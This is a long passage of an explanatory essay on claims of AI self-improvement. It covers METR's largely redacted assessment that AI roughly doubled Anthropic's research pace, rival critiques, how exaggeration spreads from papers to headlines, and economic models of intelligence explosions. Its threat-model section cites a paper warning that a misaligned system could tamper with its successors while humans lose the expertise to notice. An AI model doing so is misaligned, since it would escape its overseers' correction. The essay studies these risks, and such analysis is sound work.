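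Most of the evidence behind METR's judgement is not public. Anthropic was allowed to redact confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it would not necessarily settle the matter. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redactions.

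### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. The figure is unrelated to Claude's share of merged code, which happens to be the same. The 80% applies only to the increase in pace, not to all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. On this simple reading, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help.

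METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the change. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, had already found faster progress across the industry on three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't show that AI is doing the research.

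Only months earlier, Anthropic had explained the jump in capability with Mythos Preview by saying that the gains it could identify came from "human research, not AI assistance", a statement quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved, who had worked with an older and weaker generation of models. That statement and METR's estimate could both be right, since they concern different months and models.

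Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her argument runs in the opposite direction to the coding example above:

1. Better methods are only one source of capability, and training compute is another. For overall progress to double through methods alone, methods must improve about two to three times as fast.
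2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' speed-up has to be the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. As faster research uses up the easier ideas, keeping up the new pace takes still more work. Cotra's rough estimate of the speed-up needed by now is ten times.

Cotra points out that Anthropic staff informally report a figure close to hers, about twelve times. The match offers only limited support, since staff estimates have been too high before and her own figure could be off by a lot. But her argument explains why doubling the pace of progress is a much larger change than doubling the amount of code. If she is roughly right, people who dismiss "only twice as fast" are underestimating how much the work has changed.

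Tadepalli disputes METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the extra progress. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a reason to buy them more computing for experiments, and that computing produces some of the progress. He estimates that counting this contribution separately brings AI's share below half. Greenblatt's formula can be used for a rough comparison. If labour and research computing grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce METR's 80% to 44%.

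*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. But steady fourfold growth was also part of the earlier pace of progress, so computing could explain an acceleration only if the amount available for research were growing faster than before. Part of the disagreement is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought more computing because its AI systems could use it for research, AI caused the extra progress indirectly, even though the added computing also contributed.

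### Salvaggio's criticism

Salvaggio's article appeared on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. He objects that the tests behind METR's estimate have answers a program can check, and that companies now train their models on such problems. He accepts that the better scores are real but says they do not show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to drive their own improvement. A program can check code, but it generally can't check whether a question is worth asking.

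He supports this with a study from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents questions from papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, and the human researchers then graded the agents' work. The agents could build the framework for an experiment, but they kept following approaches that had clearly failed and did not use feedback. Salvaggio compares such a closed loop to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. He argues that copies of one model tend to choose the same tasks, and that improvement needs something different to enter the loop.

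This is a good argument against the idea that today's agents could run a laboratory alone, but a weaker one against METR's finding, which concerns a company where people still choose the direction of research. Agents that fail when left alone can still double the company's pace if researchers notice when an approach has failed and redirect them. METR also concedes much of the point about benchmarks by referring to "well-specified tasks."

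How much of AI research is checkable remains in dispute. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. In one of its experiments, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% over 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

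Anthropic also tested research judgement more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Various models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A Claude model acting as judge, which knew how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the company's best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been good, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models are improving at this, but the 64% comes from cases selected because the researcher had chosen badly.

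Salvaggio also questions METR's independence, writing that Anthropic commissioned the report. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Salvaggio's suspicion of a company about to sell shares is reasonable, since fast progress attracts investors. But Anthropic had recently made a more modest claim in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic wrote that the factor plausibly exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company may already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for such acceleration.

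### A before-and-after study of one company

Researchers can remove one part of a small system and run it again, as Zhang and colleagues did with the Darwin Gödel Machine, but they can't run a second Anthropic for a year without Claude. METR instead compares one company at two points in time. The company's computing, staff and training methods also changed over that period, so the 80% is an expert judgement rather than a measured difference between two conditions.

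In other ways this evidence is stronger. Anthropic started with a model that was among the best in the world, where improvements are hard to find, while the Darwin Gödel Machine started with a deliberately simple agent. METR also measured how fast successive models improved over a year, which is much closer to the subject of Good's argument than one system's score on one test. Models released during that year helped with the work that followed, so earlier improvements could contribute to later ones.

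However, outsiders are far less likely to find a mistake in these claims than in a published paper. Huang and colleagues could rerun the debate experiment they doubted, and Chandak and colleagues could compare suspicious baselines with published scores. Outsiders can't run either check on AECI scores for unreleased models or on evidence that Anthropic has redacted.

The same problem affects what is known about other companies. A report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Axios described in January 2026, warned that policymakers depended too heavily on what companies chose to disclose about automated research. Perrigo (2026) wrote in TIME in October, in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were working to make self-improving AI a reality while warning of its dangers. Zuckerberg's letter and OpenAI's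 "early signs" came with no figures that an outside group could examine. METR's result describes Anthropic, and the estimate was lower, at 1.4, when METR included other developers' models. This is a reason not to assume that every laboratory has sped up as much.

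## Where exaggeration enters between paper and headline

Most people hear about an AI result only after it has gone through several stages, and someone leaves something out at each one. Researchers run an experiment, put the scores in a table, choose a few of them for the abstract (the summary at the top of a paper), and pick a title. They or their employer then announce the work in a post or press release. Newsletters and news outlets write about it, and some readers see only a chatbot's summary.

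Reflexion went through most of these stages. Shinn and colleagues tried the method with GPT-4 on five programming tests, and the score fell on one. The abstract gives a score for only one test, HumanEval, where it rose. The researchers' notes to the software described the method as "a simple retry technique". Two of them later wrote that it used "decision-making processes once thought to be unique to human intelligence", and New Atlas quoted that description.

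The stages don't always come in this order. New Atlas published its story before the paper included any HumanEval results, so readers who followed the link to check the 88% figure would not have found it.

### The stage at which each claim went too far

The table lists the best-known claims from the earlier sections and the first stage at which each one went beyond the data.

| Claim | What it left out or changed | Where it first outran the data |
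|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 is 30% more accurate after critiquing itself | Low borrowed baseline, outside checks | Authors' blog post, then the headline |
| Self-Refine adds about 20 points on average | Average mixes different kinds of score | Abstract |
| Language models can't self-correct | Result covered reasoning without outside feedback | Other researchers' shorthand |
| "Recursively self-improving LMs" | One round of training | Newsletter title |
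| TTRL gains 211% | Relative gain on 30 problems | Abstract |
| Random rewards greatly improve mathematics | Starting score was too low | Results table |
| Absolute Zero uses "ZERO DATA" | Earlier training on human text | The paper's own wording |
| Self-rewarding models lead to AGI | Two self-graded rounds, a judge that favours length | Newsletters and commentary |
| SEAL "can rewrite its own code" | It writes training text and settings | Post on X |
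| GPT-5.3-Codex helped create itself | Engineers used early versions as a tool | Company announcement |
| Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code | Figure covers merged code only | Article about the company's report |
| Anthropic develops AI twice as fast | Finding covers well-specified tasks | News report |

In six of the twelve cases, the authors or the company exaggerated before any outsider wrote about the work. Some of these classifications are debatable. "Can Self-Improve" was a fair title for the PaLM paper, and Clark added "recursively". But the researchers had also compared their method to how "a human brain sometimes learns". Clark quoted that comparison, which suggests a continuing process more than a single round of fine-tuning does.

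Some news reports were more careful than the promotion. The Decoder warned that PaLM's training answers could be wrong, and Harrison Dupré named the older models behind most of Reflexion's results. TechTalks' headline, *LLMs can’t self-correct in reasoning tasks, DeepMind study finds*, kept the most important limit and dropped only the "Yet" from the paper's title. The article also explains how correct answers had contributed to earlier gains.

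The same few changes of meaning keep recurring:

- A relative gain becomes a plain gain: SEAL's 13.5 percentage points became a "40% boost" on X.
- One task becomes a general ability: a score on short Python problems became GPT-4 being "more accurate".
- One round becomes a continuing process: PaLM trained once on its own answers and became "recursively self-improving".
- An outside check disappears: SEAL learned from questions and answers that people had written, but a newsletter described it as improving "without human intervention".
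- The scaffold becomes the model: the Darwin Gödel Machine edited an agent's Python program and became known as AI that rewrites itself.

Familiar words make these changes easy. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, coined the term "glosslighting" for using an everyday word in a narrow technical sense while benefiting from its ordinary meaning. If someone objects, the speaker can fall back on the technical definition. One of their examples is the paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, which leaves open in its text whether the network is "reasoning" but states in its title that the method "Elicits Reasoning". LaCroix and colleagues do not assume that anyone means to deceive, since a word can have this effect even when the speaker intends only the narrow sense. "Self-improvement" fits the pattern, because it can mean one round of fine-tuning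 to a specialist but suggests to almost everyone else a machine that keeps getting better by itself.

### Overstatement in the papers themselves

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) measured how often papers on recursive self-improvement claim more than they test. (These are not the Chen and colleagues who sorted 1,250 papers.) The study examined 90 papers whose authors described their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 30% of them, the title, abstract or introduction presented a broader setting than the experiments covered. An AI assistant did most of the classification, and it seems to have been too lenient. In a random sample that people checked, the share was 55% (12 of 22).

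Some of the statements in this count are ambitions rather than false claims. For example, one paper on coding and science questions says self-improvement must eventually work in fields where argument or replication settles what is correct, which gives a reason for doing the research but doesn't report a result. HELIX is a clearer mismatch. Its title names the joint evolution of a model and its harness, but the paper says in its limitations section that it doesn't train an updated model.

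Recursive claims, that a system had become better at making improvements, had the least support. Of the 90 papers, 26 made such a claim. The direct test is to give an earlier and a later version of the improver the same starting system and budget, then compare what they produce. Only four of the 26 papers reported this test, though 23 reported a related comparison. On the direct test, the updated improver in MetaRSI, a system by Tan and colleagues, added 7.2 points to a released system, while the original added 4.9. In another project, AIDE², two improvers finished at 0.780 and 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

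Overstatement can also start before anyone writes an abstract. Chen and colleagues found that 11 of the papers reported whichever saved version scored best on the benchmark itself, which favors lucky results. Almost three-quarters described a single run of the improvement loop or did not say how many runs there were.

*Position* (Oh, 2026) reports a similar weakness in claims that a model is "state of the art". Such a claim usually means that the model has the highest average score, but readers are likely to assume that it is clearly better on most tasks. In more than half of the comparisons between top models on ten public leaderboards, the lead did not justify that assumption because it was too small, varied between tasks, or disappeared when one dataset was removed.

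The language of abstracts has also become stronger. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (Rangarajan and Krishnan, 2026) measures how often papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, use sensational words, such as those stressing novelty or importance. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, faster than in preprints outside machine learning. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) describes a similar trend in American biomedical research, where a study of about 2.4 million abstracts found significant growth in hype words between 1985 and 2020.

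James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, are developing a tool to check whether a paper's evidence supports its wording, which a word count can't show. It compares each claim in the abstract or introduction with the evidence in the rest of the paper, then scores the overstatement from 0 to 1. The team chose a scale because overstated claims are rarely outright false. Language models produced the tool's training scores, and two human experts checked a sample of only 30 claims, with substantial but imperfect agreement.

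### What happens in press releases and news

The best measurements of exaggeration after a paper is finished come from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the peer-reviewed papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it claimed more than the paper did, for example by saying that wine causes a disease when the paper reported only a correlation.

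| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories, if the release did | News stories, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Correlation presented as cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Non-human research applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues found that most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the press release. Their study does not prove that the releases caused it, because something in a paper could tempt a press officer and a journalist to make the same mistake independently. But journalists rely heavily on releases, and universities rarely issue one without the scientists' approval. Sumner and colleagues therefore place most of the responsibility on the scientists, who work in a culture of competition between universities.

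*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) used a randomised trial to test whether the wording of press releases affects the wording of news stories. Nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 releases shortly before publication. The researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four suggested edits: wording that matched the strength of the evidence, a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, both changes, or only a neutral synonym. They then checked 2,257 news stories without knowing which edit they had suggested for each release.

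In the randomised comparison, news headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases where the researchers had tried to align the claims and 52% where they had not. The main claims in the stories did not differ significantly between the two groups. The trial had little chance of finding a large effect, because many releases in the comparison group were already cautious and press offices accepted only 35 of the 59 proposed changes to claims. When Adams and colleagues grouped the releases by their final wording, the gap in headlines widened to 60% versus 32%. That comparison was not randomised, and offices that choose careful wording may differ in other ways.

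Both studies found that caution reduced coverage little or not at all. In the trial, 55% of releases received coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to align their claims with the evidence. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that such overstatement fell after the 2014 study. Press offices may have been responding to that study, but the timing alone can't show this.

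These percentages do not apply directly to AI. Sumner and colleagues used peer-reviewed papers as their baseline, whereas the famous AI stories often began with an unreviewed preprint, blog post or company report. Many reached the public through newsletters and social media, without a university press office. And when a company reports on its own models, it employs the scientists, the press officers and the salespeople.

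The finding most likely to carry over to coverage of language models is that news tends to repeat exaggeration in its source. Treating a benchmark score as a general ability is also much like applying a mouse study to people. Both mistakenly assume that a measurement, which may be sound, holds somewhere the researchers did not test.

*Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found mostly cautious coverage of AI in three major American newspapers. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors were talking about their own tools. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from 2020 to 2023. The study found less hype than critics had assumed, but the newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable. João Magalhães, one of the researchers, said this served the interests of large technology companies.

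Large newspapers are not typical of what people read about AI, and most of the claims in the table spread through other channels. Reporters also depend on how researchers describe their work. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) notes that both developers and critics of AI use magical or superhuman language, and that journalists may lack the technical background to describe a system correctly even when researchers explain it precisely.

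### Machine-written summaries

A chatbot can broaden a claim even when it was carefully worded in the paper. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. It looked for three changes: a result about particular patients becoming a statement about patients in general, the past tense becoming the present, and a finding becoming a recommendation. One paper had found that two doses of the drug dulaglutide worked better than a placebo over 26 weeks in certain young people with diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option".

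The table gives results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained a broad conclusion. Each number shows how many more of the model's summaries contained one.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |

Three of these four models did worse when asked for accuracy. Across all the models tested with this request, it roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why the request had this effect. They suggest that training may reward confident, widely applicable answers, which would explain only the general tendency toward broad conclusions.

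They also compared the models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for doctors. The models' odds of drawing a broad conclusion were nearly five times the experts'. The gap might have been smaller if the comparison had been with university press officers. Many of the changes were mild, since turning "did not increase" into "does not increase" was enough to count. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, though the same method could be used to test them.

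The same kind of shift would turn "GPT-4 solved more of these 164 problems" into "reflection makes GPT-4 better at programming". It can also happen more than once before the claim reaches a reader. *AI wrote nearly a quarter of corporate press releases in 2024* (2025) reports AI-assisted writing in an average of 17% of the company and government texts that researchers analysed. University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* reports that over 9% of American newspaper articles contain some AI-written text. A reader may then ask another model to summarise the article.

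### Who gains from a stronger claim

Bold writing seems to bring researchers more attention. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, studied 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading AI conference. To separate style from substance, they had a language model write 30 new abstracts for each paper from the same methods and results, in styles from cautious to visionary. A model judge then compared the real abstract with each new one and picked whichever made stronger claims. In the comparisons that people also checked, the majority agreed with the judge 88% of the time.

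The researchers turned these choices into a score with the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to rank players from the results of their games:

P(a beats b) = πₐ / (πₐ + π_b)

π is the strength of an abstract's claims, and the abstract's score is log π. Each additional unit of score multiplies the odds that an abstract is rated stronger than any given other abstract by about 2.7.

The score was almost unrelated to reviewers' marks. But among papers with the same average mark, year and subfield, each extra unit of the score was associated with about 25 more citations and three more mentions in news outlets and blogs. An extra point from reviewers was associated with about 89 more citations. Qiu and colleagues explain the difference between reviewers and the wider audience by noting that reviewers judge the whole paper, while other readers often read only the abstract. Their study is observational,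 so the papers with bold abstracts may also have had more exciting ideas.

This is compatible with the health studies, even though exaggeration brought no clear gain in coverage there. A release from a leading university already has journalists' attention, whereas a preprint competes with thousands of others (ICLR alone received more than 10,000 submissions in 2025). Sumner and colleagues also could not rule out a moderate benefit. Releases with exaggerated advice got coverage 59% of the time and the others 52%, but the true difference could have been as large as 21 percentage points.

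Some of the boldness is unintentional. Average boldness scores at ICLR rose sharply after 2023, and Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the rise to AI writing tools. They estimate that AI wrote 21% of the text in the boldest tenth of recent abstracts and 9% in the most cautious tenth. They also found it harder to get the model to write cautious abstracts than bold ones.

Besides citations, companies stand to gain investors, customers and staff from fast progress. They can also have reasons to understate their progress, as Anthropic did in its public risk report. News outlets need readers, and their journalists have to produce more stories in less time. Adams and colleagues point out that an editor, not the reporter, normally writes the headline, so the most widely shared words in a story come from someone further from the research.

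Titles have to simplify, and nobody expects one to include a baseline and a confidence interval. A title that leaves out details can still be accurate, as the PaLM paper's was. It becomes misleading when it leads readers to expect something the experiment did not find. New Atlas ran the headline "GPT-4 becomes 30% more accurate when asked to critique itself". "GPT-4 codes better after testing and reflecting on its work" has the same number of words, ten, but keeps both the task and the outside check.

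## Effects on researchers' threat models

The phrase "self-improving AI" covers two threat models, and strong evidence for one can be weak evidence for the other. In the single-system model, one AI system rapidly improves its own abilities with little outside input. In the laboratory model, a company's research speeds up as AI does more of it, and no system has to rewrite itself.

METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) traces much of the confusion to the term "recursive self-improvement", which can mean any AI contribution to AI development, fully autonomous AI development, or feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses it in the last sense. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the phrase spread quickly on social media after Anthropic published figures on the productivity of engineers at its laboratory.

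*Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article in Der Spiegel, cited one of those figures. "Foom" is an older word for a rapid rise in AI ability, and the article describes a model that programs a better copy of itself, which then programs a better one still. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that Anthropic's use of AI for coding was not yet real self-improvement, because people still choose what to improve and check the results.

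### One system or a whole laboratory

The single-system model rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Result that would support it | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| The system can judge its own changes | Gains over many rounds without tests, answer keys or human ratings | Gains that disappear or reverse without an outside check |
| It gets better at improving itself | An updated improver beats a frozen one on the same budget | The frozen improver does just as well |
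| Later gains are not much smaller than earlier ones | Steady or growing gains over many rounds | Levelling off |
| The improvement is general | Gains on unrelated tasks | Gains only on the test that guided the search |

Most of the published experiments weaken the case for this threat model. Language models that graded their own work levelled off or got worse after several rounds, and the more successful loops usually relied on a program or known answers to check the work. The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some support, because letting improved agents make the next changes added 11 of the 30 points it gained on SWE-bench. But these experiments had small budgets and used models that are now old, so a stronger system might do better.

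The laboratory model makes different assumptions:

| Assumption | Result that would support it | Result that would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does a growing share of the research | AI completes whole research tasks with little supervision | More code but no more discoveries |
| Other steps do not hold the work up | Models improve faster while computing grows at its old rate | Longer waits for experiments and reviews |
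| New improvements do not become too hard to find | The pace keeps rising from one generation to the next | One jump, then a steady pace |
| Safety work falls behind | Less time to test each model before the next arrives | Safety research speeds up just as much |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the harms that could follow from an intelligence explosion, which it defines as AI compressing years of progress into months or less. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper. Defences might not keep up, since AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but vaccines need factories while viruses spread by themselves. People who no longer do the research could also lose the expertise to notice faults, and a misaligned system could then tamper with its successors.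 A state could also turn a modest military lead into a decisive one.

### The mathematics of a feedback loop

Suppose the first round of improvement brings a gain g, and each later gain is r times the one before. After n rounds, the total is

g + gr + gr² + … + grⁿ⁻¹ = g(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

or simply n × g if r is exactly 1. When r is below 1, the total never passes g/(1 − r). When r is 1 or more, it grows without limit. The table shows the total for a first gain of 10 points, on a scale with no maximum.

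| Rounds | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 21 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 50 | 61 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 100 | 159 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 200 | 573 |

After one round, all three columns show 10. Because r compares one gain with the next, a one-round result such as PaLM's gives almost no information about r, however large the gain.

Results from a few rounds can also mislead. When researchers rebuilt the self-rewarding method on Llama-3-8B, its four rounds added 1.4, 3.5, 4.5 and 0.6 points. Anyone who had stopped after the third round would have estimated r to be above 1, but the fourth gain was about an eighth of the third. Liu and colleagues warn that even when an improver gets better over a few generations, this does not establish lasting acceleration.

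The formula also leaves out how long each round takes. Ord (2026) calls this the generation time in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and argues that researchers have neglected it. Suppose every round adds the same 10 points, the first takes 12 months, and each later round takes half as long as the last. On paper, infinitely many rounds then fit into 24 months. If every round takes at least three months, capability stays finite at every date, no matter how fast the gains grow. Three months is realistic, since Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take that long or longer.

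Ord argues that a loop with a fixed generation time can still grow faster than exponentially, but without the runaway growth to infinity that some economic models imply and nobody expects of a real system.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

Economists usually model continuous progress instead of separate rounds. They also call their key quantity r, but it measures something different, so it appears here as R. Chan and colleagues use this equation:

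dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research and better software provides proportionally more AI researchers, E grows in step with A. Progress then speeds up if R = λ/β is above 1. An R below 1 is less restrictive than an r below 1, because the growth rate of A falls but A can still rise without limit.

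Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated R for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so R could be above or below 1 in two of the three fields.

Chan and colleagues calculated what the average values of λ (1.40) and β (1.01) would mean. Each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. They start the calculation when AI has taken over all AI research, and they assume that nothing else slows progress.

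The data behind R are poor. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published in a field, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from bigger machines, which would make R too high. But most estimates leave out better scaffolds and post-training, which could make R too low.

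In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden guessed that such an explosion had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. That warning is fair for all such models, because writing a guess as an equation makes it easier to examine but adds no evidence for it.

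Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask about the present instead. They want to know whether AI already helps research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing. Their condition multiplies three responses:

(algorithms to research effort) × (research effort to AI capability) × (AI capability to algorithms) > 1

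They put the first at about 1 and the last at about 6.5, so the middle one has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to make research about 15% more productive.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If staff became four times as productive over that period, as an Anthropic survey suggested, each point raised productivity by about 9% on average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the true average further below the threshold. But they also think the gain per point is rising. They published in September 2026, before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

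Their paper also describes how an acceleration could be real but limited. If a piece of code already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. AI could also get much better at research with checkable results but improve less elsewhere. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) similarly argues that automating AI research is not enough to produce an AI that is superhuman in every field.

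### The dispute over computing

A company with millions of AI researchers might still lack the computers to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their main model, it does so well enough that AI progress could keep accelerating. In their alternative model, test runs have to grow along with the largest training runs, so labour hardly replaces computing power and extra researchers achieve little without extra machines.

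Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reply in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training more efficient, so the same computers could run more tests each year. Chan and colleagues point out that this doesn't remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, because better algorithms improve the largest training runs just as much. The test runs then have to keep up with a more advanced model. The disagreement depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work at full scale, and only AI companies have most of the data that would settle it.

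Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may have come from better data, and that much of the measured efficiency gain may come from a few changes that help most at large scale. If so, past progress depended more on increases in computing power than the estimates of R assume. But Epoch AI also says that some analyses of a software explosion used overly conservative estimates, so corrections would not lower every figure.

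### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doubts that this leads to an explosion. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter, he says recursive self-improvement needs a loop that is closed, that amplifies itself, and that loses no efficiency as it runs. He expects friction to break all three conditions:

- AI agents are good at improving one score, such as a model's error on a test set. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and a better score often doesn't mean a more useful model.
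- Extra agents bring less and less. One researcher can direct three or four agents well, but few people could think of 300 tasks for agents every day. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions.
- People decide who gets the computers. Lambert doubts that a company would hand billions of dollars' worth of computing to AI systems working alone.

He compares the excitement with the hype over AutoML, software for designing models automatically, which never changed his job during his doctorate. He expects that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

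One reader of Interconnects asked whether the friction was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". The question is important because a limit on how many agents a person can direct matters less once AI can direct agents well. Lambert anticipates this and replies that the models will soon run into the same limit. Another reader argued that models would write ever better training data, starting with mathematics, where useful material is almost unlimited.

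Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turned a related doubt into a model. They name Lambert among several people who say that AI working alone picks only the low-hanging fruit of research, and they compare AI to a robot helping someone pick apples. The robot can speed up the early harvest a great deal but the rest very little. METR considers several such limits, including data, computing and skills that apply only to research, and doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

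METR's later assessment of Anthropic does not refute Lambert's argument. He predicted a year or more of rapid progress, which is consistent with a company doubling its pace once and then continuing at the new speed. If the pace rises again in 2027 without a matching increase in computing, his argument will be much harder to defend.

### What researchers cite

Researchers' most detailed arguments about threats rarely cite the early papers, which should appear there if exaggerated headlines had shaped their threat models. The 92 references in Chan and colleagues' paper include AlphaEvolve but not Reflexion, Self-Refine, self-rewarding models, SEAL or the Darwin Gödel Machine. Jeff Clune co-wrote both that paper and the one on the Darwin Gödel Machine, so unfamiliarity does not explain the omission. Cunningham and colleagues cite none of the six.

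Both papers rely instead on company reports, measurements of what AI can do, and economic studies of research. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also considers studies of the returns to research in its discussion of an intelligence explosion, but calls the evidence inconclusive. It adds that AI researchers' survey answers on the subject have stayed fairly stable, with a median 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level AI. A stable median is weak evidence that the first wave of headlines changed few researchers' minds, though it could hide changes in both directions.

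Readers on an AI safety forum in 2022 noticed that the PaLM paper had little to do with the kind of self-improvement they worried about. *Research agenda supervising AIs improving AIs*, however, describes a threat that resembles the methods in the early papers. In this threat, AI systems keep finding better training data and train themselves or their successors on it. The agenda tentatively treats this as riskier than AI improving its own architecture, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data. The resemblance does not show that a particular paper inspired the agenda.

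Forecasts have their own sources. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman, based on trends, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. A later model from the same project, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), is presented as part of a line of forecasts that began with estimates of how much computing the human brain uses. By August 2026, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were using the length of coding tasks AI can finish, how much it speeds up engineers, and company revenue.

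The documented influence therefore comes mainly from evidence about laboratories. Headlines may still have affected which topics students chose or which projects attracted money, but that is conjecture because it can't be determined from reference lists.

### The November 2026 forecast

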